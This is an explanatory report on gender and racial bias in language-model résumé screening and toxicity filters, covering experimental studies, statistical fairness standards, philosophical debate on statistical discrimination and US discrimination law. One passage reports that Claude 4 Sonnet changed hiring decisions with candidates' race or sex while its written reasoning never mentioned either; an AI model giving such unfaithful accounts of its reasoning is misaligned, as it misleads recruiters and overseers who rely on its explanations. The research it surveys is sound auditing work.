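### More job offers for women, higher pay for men

Asking the same models a different question can reverse the result. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real résumés under men's and women's names, or under neutral names with pronouns. They asked the models in separate requests how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them.

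The models were 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet five of the seven offered women less money. The pay gap was under 3 cents in the dollar across all industries, though it reached 11 cents for one model in consulting. The models are old, because the work began as a 2024 thesis. But the same models read the same résumés for all three questions (whether to hire, how qualified the candidate was and how much to pay), so the difference must come from the questions.

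One possible reason is that "Would you hire this person?" obviously calls for a fair decision, and developers have probably trained models on similar questions. A model may treat a question about pay as a request to predict what such a person usually earns, which is less for women. Gerszberg and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question looks like it could reveal bias.

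*Before a Human Reads the Name* confirmed the pattern for pay on a larger scale in November 2026. It used 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98 to 2.82 per cent of the average for women.

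Giving a model the role of the fairness-trained expert did not reliably narrow the gap. Telling it to base its estimate on the name alone widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations, even though the model still received the whole résumé. Differences between racial groups varied much more from model to model.

### Is it the name or the adjectives?

Besides changing names and pronouns, the researchers gave the men's and women's versions descriptions that fit common stereotypes, such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men, and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. A model might therefore have favoured a résumé for its wording, much as Amazon's tool favoured verbs that male engineers used.

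To separate the two, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and also tried the mixed versions, with a man's name and the women's descriptions or the reverse. The total gap is then the sum of two parts:

total gap = effect of name and pronouns + effect of descriptions

The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter, as percentages of the average salary estimate for women. The effect of the name includes the effect of the title "Mr", "Mrs" or "Ms".

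| Model | Name and pronouns | Descriptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

A man's name raised the salary in three of the four models, but when the models played the senior expert, it did so significantly only for Llama. The men's descriptions raised the salary in all eight cases, so removing names and pronouns from these résumés would have left about 40 per cent of DeepSeek's salary gap and about two-thirds of Llama's and Mistral's.

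Real résumés are probably less stereotyped than these, so the wording may matter less in practice. Some of the descriptions could also be relevant to pay, since a technical lead and a people manager may do different jobs. The effect of the name is better evidence of discrimination, because "Mr" or "she/her" gives no information about a person's work.

The models also wrote short recommendations, which used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men. Most of this difference arose because the models repeated words from the résumés. The difference could still matter, because a recruiter who reads only the recommendation would see the stereotyped description but not the work history.

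### Prompts that resemble real hiring

Telling a model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy, and it works well in simple tests. But Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the instruction can fail when the prompt is more like one a real company would use.

Researchers gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed the names, and added one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.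 Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, and whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The phrases about diversity in Meta's description do not seem to explain the preference, because the gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted them. Asking the commercial models to reason step by step removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and later introduce bias by adding a sentence about high standards.

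The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who read only the reasoning for one applicant could not have noticed the bias.

Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The college acted as a proxy for race, although it may also have suggested other things, such as prestige.

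### A repair inside the model

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it calculates at each layer to represent each piece of text. They separately averaged the activations for texts about men and texts about women, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents sex. They found a direction for race in the same way.

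While the model reads a résumé, the repair sets every activation to a neutral point along that direction:

new activation = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the original activation, u is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, and v · u is the activation's position along u. The neutral point b is halfway between the two groups' average positions. Suppose that texts about men average 5 along the direction for sex and texts about women average 1, so b is 3. An activation at 4.6 in a man's résumé and one at 1.2 in a woman's both move to 3. The parts of each activation at right angles to u stay the same.

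The repair reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the résumés with college names, although the researchers had found the directions using other texts, which stated race and sex or signalled them through names and pronouns. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

The method resembles the strong cleaning of word vectors, which also removed a direction for gender. Its main drawback is that it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which an employer has when running an open model on its own computers but not when using a commercial model over the internet. Karvonen and Marks tried it only for Black and white candidates and for men and women, so other groups would need their own directions and tests.

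### Why the results conflict

Tests of the same model can give opposite results. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 made-up résumés from 0 to 100. Women's résumés scored 0.45 points higher than men's on average, whereas Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men.

The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but that is unlikely to fully explain why their results differ. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two other studies that used the same version as each other. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, and the other found none. A different prompt or set of résumés can change the result.

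Averages can also hide opposite effects. An and colleagues compared each group with white men:

| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of passing a cutoff of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women, while Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men. These differences average to a penalty of only 0.07 points for Black applicants, which makes the model look almost neutral on race. The racial gaps that Gao and colleagues report also combine men and women, so they could hide a penalty for Black men.

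The published version of the study, by An and colleagues, covers several models, including GPT-4o. The researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, describes the same pattern in leading models, which favour women and disadvantage Black men.

Bias can also depend on the industry. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare.

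Some systems turn the job advertisement and each résumé into vectors and rank the résumés by how closely their vectors match the advertisement's, without asking a model any question. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models of this kind. According to the University of Washington, these favoured white-associated names 85 per cent of the time and women's names only 11 per cent of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. The percentages measure how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. These results are nearly the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found in newer chat models. Training a model to give fair answers may do little for a system that compares vectors.

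### What the form of the answer can hide

A yes-or-no answer can also miss differences that a score shows. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four recent open models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. When they removed three required qualifications from a résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the candidate less often for only two of the 14 jobs, but its scores from 0 to 100 fell for all 14. A bias could likewise lower a group's scores without changing the model's yes-or-no answers.

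When a model compares two résumés, their order also affects its choice. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. A paired test that always put the woman's résumé second would therefore find a preference for women in a model that had none. Researchers can avoid this by trying both orders, but an employer that compares applicants once, in the order they applied, will still treat some of them unfairly.

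Roy and colleagues also tested 400 names from ten groups defined by sex and racial or ethnic background. Three of the models showed no significant differences in score. Nemotron showed 29 such differences. For example, it gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. In a separate test of Indian surnames, none of the models showed a significant difference by caste.

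Individual names could still make a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B scored a weakened IT résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, and they also found differences in the other direction, so it is not evidence of bias against a caste. It suggests that a single score can be a poor basis for rejecting someone.

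### Models and groups still untested

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Roy and colleagues tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in late 2026. Gao's team mostly used smaller models from these companies, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and turned off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning changed the results for Karvonen and Marks, so GPT-5.4-mini might behave differently with reasoning turned on. The five models in *Before a Human Reads the Name* include GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since retired.

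These researchers also tested models directly rather than the screening products that employers buy, such as Workday's, which is the subject of a discrimination lawsuit. A product may use its own instructions, remove names or combine a model's score with other data. Any of these steps could change who benefits.

None of these studies tested sexual orientation, so there is much less evidence on how language models treat gay applicants than on how they treat women and Black applicants.

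### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Employers often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for racial bias. They recruited 575 people online and got usable data from 528. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

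Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often participants chose two white candidates, first without advice and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose two white candidates |
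|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favour other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, they copied the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted only when the advice was completely one-sided, and then only a little. Even participants who rated the advice as poor often followed it. When the advice for well-paid jobs always favoured non-white candidates, these participants chose two white candidates about 45 percentage points less often than they did without advice.

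The real biases measured in most paired tests are much smaller than the simulated ones, which may make them even harder for a reviewer to notice. A recruiter who sees a few dozen recommendations is unlikely to notice a 2-point gap. To find one, an employer would need to compare results for many applicants or run its own paired test.

Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing appeared to shift choices by about 13 per cent towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. But the differences between the individual groups were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

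The experiment probably exaggerates how readily recruiters would follow biased advice. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting the recommendation. A recruiter might object if a model preferred someone plainly worse. All the candidates were men, and the participants were not professional recruiters, although many had some hiring experience. Caliskan, one of the researchers, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that data from real hiring are almost impossible to get because they are sensitive. But in Cowgill's experiment at a software company, recruiters also agreed with the model more often when they knew what it had recommended.

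## When an unequal score is discrimination

A paired test can show that a system scores two groups differently, but not that the difference is unfair. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Statistics can still make a complaint of discrimination precise, because the person complaining has to say which number should have been equal for both groups.

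### Three statistical standards

Researchers have proposed many such standards. The philosopher Brian Hedden discusses eleven, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. The table applies three of them to a recruiting tool that looks for suitable applicants and a filter that looks for toxic comments.

| Standard | Recruiting tool | Toxicity filter |
|---|---|---|
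| Equal selection rates | The tool picks the same share of women as of men | The filter flags the same share of comments about gay people as of other comments |
| Equal error rates | The tool rejects the same share of suitable women as of suitable men, and picks the same share of unsuitable ones | The filter flags the same share of harmless comments in each group, and misses the same share of toxic ones |
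| Calibration | Of the women who score 0.7, 70 per cent are suitable, and the same is true of the men | Of the comments that score 0.7, 70 per cent are toxic, whether or not they are about gay people |

Equal selection is the easiest standard to check, because it doesn't require knowing which applicants were suitable. Chouldechova thinks it fits hiring and university admissions, where an organisation may want, or the law may require, equal proportions from each group. But a tool could meet it by choosing the best men and picking women at random. The standard also works badly for toxicity filters. In Jigsaw's collection of forum comments, about 28 per cent of those about gay people were toxic, compared with 8 per cent overall. A filter that flagged only 8 per cent of the comments about gay people, to match the overall rate, would miss at least 20 of every 28 toxic ones.

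The equal error rates standard requires a system to make mistakes equally often across groups, among people who deserve the same result. Dixon and colleagues used this standard when they compared false positive rates for different identity terms. An employer can rarely apply it in full, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

A score is calibrated if it is equally good evidence in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score of 0.7 meant less for women than for men, employers would have a reason to treat a woman and a man with the same score differently. Hedden argues that calibration is the only statistical standard that fairness requires. Lily Hu replies that everyone belongs to many groups, and that an imperfect tool cannot be calibrated for all those groups.

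Calibration is also a weak requirement. If 30 per cent of female applicants and 40 per cent of male applicants are suitable, a tool that scores every woman 0.3 and every man 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, even though it uses no other information about the applicants.

### Why the standards conflict

A system can meet one standard of fairness and fail another, as a dispute over COMPAS showed. Many American courts use this program to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news website ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

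Both statements were true. In the data, 51 per cent of the Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants, and Chouldechova showed that equally reliable ratings must then produce unequal error rates. The proof is a formula that links the error rates to the base rate p, which is the share of a group that is truly positive, and to the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that are correct:

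false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose that 80 per cent of a system's positive predictions are correct in each of two groups, and that it misses 20 per cent of the true positives in each. In a group where half are positive, the false positive rate is

0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

In a group where a fifth are positive, it is

0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05

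| Per 1,000 members | Half are positive | A fifth are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |

Four out of five flags are right in both groups. But the first group has 100 wrong flags among 500 negative cases, while the second has 40 among 800. The system also fails the standard of equal selection, since it flags half of the first group and a fifth of the second.

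The gap would be wider for the Wikipedia comments, where about 57 per cent of those with "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6 per cent of all comments. Suppose 80 per cent of a filter's flags were correct and it missed 20 per cent of toxic comments, both for comments with "gay" and for all comments. It would wrongly flag about 27 per cent of the harmless comments with "gay" but only 2 per cent of harmless comments in general. People who write harmlessly about being gay would be wrongly flagged more often because of the abuse that others write.

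In hiring, false negatives are the errors that hurt applicants. Suppose a calibrated tool scores every applicant either 0.8 or 0.2, and the employer interviews only those who score 0.8.

| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 | 500, of whom 400 are suitable | 250, of whom 200 are suitable |
| Score 0.2 | 500, of whom 100 are suitable | 750, of whom 150 are suitable |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 350 (43%) |

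A score means the same for everyone, yet the employer rejects suitable women at more than twice the rate of suitable men.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They ask for calibration, and also for the truly positive members of both groups to have the same average score (a), and the truly negative members likewise (b). Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

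p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

If the base rates differ, this equation has to hold for two different values of p with the same a and b. That is possible only if a is 1 and b is 0, meaning the scores are perfect. So all three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human interviewer's judgement.

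A toxicity filter can come close to both exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. In Dixon and colleagues' test sentences, half were toxic for every identity term, so the theorem did not make the classifier's extra mistakes on sentences containing "gay" unavoidable. A filter that understands the whole sentence can also be nearly perfect on simple cases, as the newest language models largely are. A recruiting tool generally meets neither exception, because nobody can predict perfectly how an applicant will do in a job, and groups that have had unequal chances seldom have equal base rates.

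An employer therefore has to choose which standard matters most, and the choice depends on what happens after the score. A wrong high-risk rating harms a defendant if it leads to jail, but may help if it leads to useful services. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the dilemma comes from looking at each decision in isolation, and proposes asking instead how to reduce the inequality that makes the groups differ. This is sensible advice for governments, but an employer who needs to fill a vacancy soon still has to rank the applicants.

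### The argument from accuracy

An employer may see nothing wrong with acting on a group's lower base rate if the difference is real. Scholes (2014), in *You Are Not Worth the Risk*, imagines an employer who has to cut twelve good candidates to five, notices that two of them smoke, and rejects both after reading that smokers are less productive on average. The employer has nothing against smokers but uses a fact about the group in place of information about the individual. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Because it can raise profits, competition may sustain it, although economists once expected competition to put prejudiced employers at a disadvantage.

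The argument that this is not wrong has four premises:

1. The correlation is real.
2. The label measures what matters.
3. The correlation will hold when the system is in use.
4. The gain in accuracy justifies judging a person by the group's record.

Some of the correlations in Amazon's tool may have been flukes, because a model with 50,000 terms can find correlations that arise by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey gives the example of a bank whose data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that penalising applicants for an arbitrary reason like this name is not a moral concern in itself. It becomes one if all lenders use the same system, because Jamila then cannot borrow anywhere. Similarly, a fluke in a language model that thousands of employers use could shut an applicant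 out of jobs at all of them.

The toxicity classifier learned a real correlation from labels that seem to have been mostly right, and whether a text is toxic is close to what a moderator needs to know.

Hiring has no label that everyone would accept. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that an employer who does not use past hiring decisions as labels still has to decide what good work is. A police force could judge its officers by how many arrests they make or by their rapport with the community, and each measure would favour different applicants. A data-entry firm could measure the amount of data entered or the hours worked, and counting hours may disadvantage women if they do more of the household work.

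Even an accurate record of performance may reflect the workplace more than the worker. If a firm is hostile to women, the women it employs may be less productive. An algorithm trained on their records will predict low productivity for the next woman who applies, but it cannot predict what would happen if the hostility stopped.

A correlation that is real in the training data can also disappear once the system is in use. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues note that prediction works only if new cases arise in the same way as the old ones. A filter trained on arguments between Wikipedia editors may be applied to very different comments on a support forum for gay teenagers, where "gay" is mostly a friendly word or a plain description.

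In hiring, a correlation may last because employers act on it. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) describes how people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire skills, and the resulting skill gap then appears to confirm employers' low opinion of the group. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites an economic model in which statistical discrimination lowers minorities' productivity in this way, even though the groups start with equal average skills.

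Moderation could have a similar effect. Suppose 58 of every 100 comments containing "gay" are toxic, and half the people who write the other 42 stop posting because the site keeps hiding their comments. The toxic share then rises to 58 of 79, or 73 per cent, and a filter retrained on those comments would put even more weight on the word.

### Judging people by their group

The premise about accuracy fails most clearly for the text classifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey distinguishes predicting a future event from reporting a present fact, where the answer is already true or false. Whether "I am a gay man" is toxic is a present fact that can be determined from the sentence alone. Relying on how other people use "gay" makes the answer less accurate, so there is no gain in accuracy to weigh against the unfairness.

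An employer never has all the evidence about an applicant. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* argues that all prediction, by a person or a program, works by grouping. If each applicant were completely unlike everybody else, an employer could learn nothing about them from past workers.

*Differences That Make a Difference* gives the hypothetical example of an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children, and who tells a prospective employer, "Don't judge me by my group!" Her complaint is powerful but hard to turn into a general rule, because an employer who hires her for her degree also judges her by a group, the graduates of her course.

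Several philosophers deny that statistical discrimination is wrong in itself. Scholes reports that Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen does not think failing to treat people as individuals is automatically a moral problem, and sees a possible case for statistical discrimination where it helps an employer find the best-qualified people efficiently. Larry Alexander considers using proxies harmless in itself unless it hides hostility. Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* rejects the theory that stereotyping is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals. She argues that, on any reading, the theory either misidentifies the wrongful cases or does not properly explain why they are wrong.

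Others defend a more limited version of the young woman's complaint. Eidelson argued in earlier work that an employer may use generalisations, even about sex or race, but must consider how people have used their freedom to set themselves apart from their group. On this view, the employer wrongs the young woman by ignoring how she has chosen to live. Scholes argues that rejecting people because of a group statistic can degrade them and limit their freedom, even when the statistic is accurate and its use is legal.

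There are also practical reasons to restrict generalisations about some traits and not others. A model that rewards lacrosse players may be silly, but people who never played can find work elsewhere. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that race and gender have limited people's access to education, credit and housing as well as jobs. Frederick Schauer suggests that people would otherwise exaggerate and overuse generalisations about sex, so bans on sex discrimination make them rely on these generalisations less than the evidence would support.

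Under these arguments, employers may use some generalisations in hiring, but they must show that a generalisation is useful and that nothing more specific to the applicant was available. They would find it hard to show either for a penalty on the word "women's".

### Accurate predictions in an unfair world

An algorithm may predict performance correctly and still deserve criticism, because the differences it detects may come from injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that statistical standards do not explain why people object to some algorithms and accept others. Whether race influenced the output does not explain it either, since race can influence the output of algorithms people accept as well as those they object to.

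Hellman's explanation depends on how a person came to be at a disadvantage. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) gives the example of Aliyah, who goes to a poor school because the state distributed money unjustly, and later lacks the skills that employers want. An employer who turns her down for lacking them relies on accurate information, but also extends the harm of the original injustice into a new part of her life. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She thinks it gives the employer a reason to reconsider its criteria, though other reasons can outweigh this one.

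The idea fits the toxicity classifier particularly well. Because people wrote abuse about gay men, the classifier learned to flag what gay men write about themselves as toxic, which became grounds for hiding it. The victims of the abuse were then less able to take part in the discussion.

Eidelson objects to accurate predictions for a different reason. When disadvantage follows visible traits such as race or sex, it encourages stereotypes, cuts people off from useful contacts and makes future chances more unequal. Selecting the people who would perform best tends to preserve this pattern, and selecting by prediction makes it worse, because members of disadvantaged groups who would do well often look less promising beforehand. In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, women are 41 per cent of the suitable applicants but a third of those interviewed.

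Hellman and Eidelson disagree about whether history matters. Hellman's objection depends on the inequality having come from an earlier injustice, while Eidelson's would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently. Suppose that Amazon's tool penalised a women's college only by chance. Hellman's objection would not apply, but Eidelson's would, because the penalty would still help to keep women out of technical jobs.

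Eidelson's view also depends on whether a remedy works. He imagines a bank that relaxes its rules so that more Black applicants get loans. If many of them default and lose their homes, the change may increase inequality, and his argument would favour the original rules. An employer that hires people into jobs they are likely to fail at could do similar damage. Neither account establishes how much accuracy an employer should give up, but both imply that an accurate prediction is not a complete defence.

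### Whether algorithms are easier to check than people

If people also generalise, and often do it worse than an algorithm, replacing them with one may reduce discrimination. Kleinberg, Ludwig, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and their co-authors add that this should make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know the real reason for a decision. Anyone with access to an algorithm can rerun it with a different name on the résumé, which is impossible with a manager's judgement.

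The program that scores applicants is distinct from the training process that produced it. Discrimination can enter through three human choices: the outcome to predict, the information to collect about applicants, and the training procedure, including the examples it uses. An investigator with the records can examine each choice. If a firm says it trained its tool to predict punctuality because punctuality matters most, years of performance reviews may show that it never cared about punctuality before. If someone has secretly lowered women's scores, an outsider can repeat the training from the same data and see whether a more accurate model results.

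The claim holds only if companies store the training data and other components and make them available for examination. Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors warn that without such safeguards, detecting discrimination could become even harder than it is now. Amazon's tool supports both parts of their argument. The company found that the tool penalised a particular word, a level of detail no one could have got from a recruiter, but the public still does not know what the labels were.

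People are also easier to test than the argument suggests. Economists have exposed discrimination by sending employers paired applications. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works on records of decisions by either people or machines. It uses all the available information to estimate how justified a decision would be for each person, then compares how often members of different groups with equal estimates receive that decision.

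The researchers applied it to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people, and found a weapon in 1.7 per cent of frisks. The researchers used the earlier stops to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared frisk rates in the later ones.

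| Comparison with white pedestrians | Gap in frisk rates for Black and Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 13 to 14 points |
| Adjusted for everything the officers recorded | 3 to 4 points |
| Adjusted only for the estimated chance of carrying a weapon | About 15 points |

The usual method of adjusting for everything on record removed most of the gap. But the records included reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for these reasons treats them as good reasons. An auditor of a recruiting tool would make the same mistake by comparing men only with women who used verbs such as "executed" equally often on their résumés.

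This method requires knowing how decisions turned out, but officers learn whether someone has a weapon only if they frisk that person. Jung and colleagues found that large gaps would remain even if their estimates were off by half the average rate of finding weapons. Employers similarly don't learn how the applicants they reject would have performed, and they usually have much less data.

Another part of the argument is weaker for language models, because Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors had in mind a program trained to predict one stated outcome, which an investigator could question. An employer who asks a general-purpose model for "the best candidates" never has to state an outcome, and the developer is unlikely to hand over the training data. Paired tests still work, but Karvonen and Marks found that models' decisions changed with race or sex while their explanations mentioned neither,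 so a model's explanation may be no more reliable than a manager's.

Even an algorithm that is easy to check might be the wrong way to make a decision. Some philosophers think that certain decisions require a human who can appreciate their moral side, or that people have a right to an explanation so that they can correct mistakes and plan their lives. A recruiter who spends a few seconds on a résumé and gives no reasons does not meet these demands either. Algorithms therefore have no automatic advantage, but they do have one where employers keep records and let outsiders test the system.

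### Lost opportunities and demeaning portrayals

A biased recruiting tool can deny someone a job. When the sentiment analyser scored "I'm a Jew" as negative in a journalist's test, nobody lost a job or service, but researchers still count this as a representational harm, which lies in how a system portrays a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey cites, as an example, Safiya Noble's finding that searches for "Black girls" returned mostly pornography. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25 per cent more likely to return a result related to an arrest record.

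Accuracy is a weaker defence against this complaint. Critics consider the search results unfair even if Black women are more likely than other women to work in pornography. A search engine does not have to predict anyone's occupation, and a girl who searches for words that describe her has done nothing to deserve the result.

Philosophers disagree about whether a demeaning portrayal is wrong if it has no further effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination discusses theories on which discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, the disrespect it shows or its social meaning. Someone who holds a harm theory would ask whether the score hurt anyone or made prejudice more common. A program has no attitudes, so someone who holds a disrespect theory would ask whether Google's engineers gave Jewish and gay users the same consideration as others when they tested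 the product.

Hellman holds that an act can demean people because of its social meaning, regardless of intent or effects, provided that the actor has power over them. A negative score for "I'm a Jew" from one of the world's largest companies plausibly fits this description, given the history of antisemitism. Eidelson, according to the entry, objects that social meaning may not matter on its own. If a tourist innocently says a word that is a slur in the local language and nobody suffers, the tourist may not have done wrong. Google had less excuse than the tourist once researchers had shown that word vectors absorb prejudice.

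The two kinds of harm often occur together. A filter that hides "I am a gay man" denies the writer a chance to speak and marks his identity as offensive. When a language model describes female applicants as warm and male applicants as assertive, the descriptions may influence who gets the job.

Lost opportunities and demeaning portrayals need different tests. Selection and error rates can reveal lost opportunities, but an average can hide a demeaning portrayal. Google could have brought the average score for sentences about gay people to zero by raising the scores of other sentences about them, and "I'm homosexual" would still have scored −0.4.

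## Who is answerable in law

To sue, an applicant needs a legal rule that a particular company has broken and evidence that a court will accept. In the United States the main rule is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. Other federal laws protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over.

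### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It requires intent but not hostility, and an accurate generalisation is no defence. Los Angeles's water and power department once made female employees pay more into its pension fund than men because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that this was illegal, although the statistic was correct.

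A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without enough justification. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them did well, and these requirements excluded far more Black than white workers. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

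The two doctrines divide the burden of proof differently. For disparate treatment, the table shows the usual steps when there is no direct evidence of motive, such as an email admitting it.

| Step | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Applicant | Shows that she was qualified and rejected, and that the circumstances suggest discrimination | Shows that a specific practice caused a significant disparity between groups |
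| 2. Employer | Gives a legitimate reason for the rejection | Proves that the practice is related to the job and a business necessity |
| 3. Applicant | Proves that discrimination was the real reason | Shows that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it |

A plaintiff in a disparate impact case does not have to prove what the employer intended, so this doctrine suits software more naturally. Age claims are easier for the employer to defend, because it only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

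### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for deciding which disparities deserve attention. Under this four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. If an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio is

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

This is below 0.8, so the employer may have to justify its method. But the numbers are so small that, even if the method treated men and women alike, a gap of at least this size would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time.

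The rule can also miss real differences. An employer that selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,700 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.90, although chance would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 tries. Courts therefore often consider statistical significance as well, or instead. Most of the gaps researchers have found in language models would pass too. Claude 3 Haiku is an exception, because it accepted men at 0.79 times the rate for women. Title VII also protects men, so they could complain about such a tool.

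### Would a penalty on "women's" be illegal?

Amazon's recruiting tool never came before a court. Its penalty could be called disparate treatment because two applicants who had captained the same kind of chess club could get different scores solely because one résumé included the word "women's". But no person chose the penalty, which counts against calling it disparate treatment.

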